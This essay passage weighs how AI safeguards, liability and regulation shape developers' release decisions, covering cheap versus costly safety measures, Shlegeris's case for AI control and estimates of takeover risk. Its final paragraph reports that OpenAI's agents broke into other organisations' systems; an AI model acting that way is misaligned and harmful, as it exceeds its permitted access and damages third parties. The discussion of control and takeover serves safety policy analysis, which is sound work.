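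The strongest reply to the valley argument is that many developers release their systems with or without a safeguard. If the developer in the example would pay only 50 million dollars after a disaster, it would release the system even at a 15 per cent risk. The expected harm would then be 3 billion dollars, and the safeguard that cuts the risk to 5 per cent would reduce that harm by 2 billion. The case of curl's maintainers is closer to this one, because AI companies pay nothing for the hours the maintainers lose. The valley matters most where a disaster would seriously hurt the developer but hurt everyone else far more.

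Guest and colleagues give an argument but no data, and evidence from real releases is hard to interpret. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, then released the related Fable 5 once it had safeguards, which in that case did lead to wider use. But the release also gave millions of people a better model, and nobody knows whether total harm rose or fell.

Several measures can narrow the valley without giving up on safeguards. A regulator could refuse a licence to any system whose risk is too high for society. Liability raises $h$. If the developer had to pay the full 20 billion dollars, it would release the system only when the risk was below 0.5 per cent, though few companies could pay that much. Developers can also keep control of a model so they can withdraw it. Guest and colleagues are confident that such steps can make work on safeguards very beneficial overall.

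They advise public funders to favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it improves the product, since developers will pay for product improvements themselves. This complicates the search for measures that have no downside for users. A safeguard that also makes a model more useful is the easiest kind to get adopted, but it gives the developer another reason to release a system that may still be too dangerous.

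### Cheap measures or larger sacrifices

People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about how much to ask of developers. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made the case for cheap measures in an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2025. His model is a campaign in which animal welfare groups funded by Open Philanthropy, the foundation he co-founded, asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Companies often agreed after a small protest because the pledge was cheap. He estimates that about half, perhaps more, have kept it.

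Karnofsky thinks AI companies could take many measures that would make AI much safer and "that don't make them lose the race". Identifying these measures is a large job in itself, much like writing the cage-free standard. A leading company can also make the measures easier for rivals to copy by developing them and showing that they work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

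Karnofsky doesn't expect one company's sacrifice to achieve much. He says that if Anthropic slowed down, most of its rivals would be delighted and carry on. He also believes that only government policy can reduce the risk to a low level, so he thinks low-cost measures would help but not solve the problem. He acknowledges that he is far from neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder.

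Buck Shlegeris's essay *Ten people on the inside*, from January 2025, describes a bleaker case, in which only ten employees at a careless company worry seriously about AI systems acting against people's wishes. They might have 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Their measures must need few resources and not make anyone else's job harder, or the company will remove the measures. Shlegeris argues that ten such people could still reduce the risk substantially, and that outside researchers should develop techniques for them to use.

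Commenters on the essay doubted that the ten could do so much. One, citing experience at Google, wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder, and guessed that the group would get closer to 0.3 per cent of the computing power. The one partial exception this commenter accepted was monitoring the company's own use of AI without delaying the work. A measure that places no burden on users can therefore still fail because it annoys the developer's engineers.

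Shlegeris writes in the Redwood Research essay describing the safety-usefulness model that he is now less keen on having a few insiders use techniques that take little money or effort, and keener on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. He expects developers to run a risk of AI takeover of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent a year, which he thinks regulators would consider insane if they believed it. If he is anywhere near right, a measure that removes a third of the risk would still leave far too much.

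Even with affordable measures in place, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey gave five of the 24 risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and they put none of the 24 below 5 per cent. These figures are hard to take literally, and a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, which is a much lower threshold. But they suggest that affordable measures won't be enough.

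How many developers adopt a measure can matter as much as how well it works. Suppose five developers each cause 20 units of harm. A cheap measure that removes 20 per cent of a developer's harm averts 20 units if all five adopt it, but only 8 if two do. A costly measure that removes 80 per cent averts 16 units if one developer adopts it alone. If that developer loses a quarter of its business to rivals without the measure, and the harm moves with the customers, it averts only 12. A law requiring all five to adopt the costly measure would avert 80.

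But such a law might require the wrong thing. Shlegeris argues that a developer under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will try to satisfy them, which isn't the same as reducing risk. Outsiders find it easier to demand measures that are simple to explain and check. For example, X's decision to charge for Grok's image tools was easy to see, but it was weaker than the refusal rule that followed.

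He advises judging a demand partly by how easily outsiders can win it and verify the result. He therefore favours AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. Outsiders can test these limits more easily than a model's intentions, so the methods should hold up better at a company that adopts them half-heartedly.

Since these essays and interviews, developers have shown that they will sometimes make large sacrifices. In 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI took its most drastic steps only after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems.
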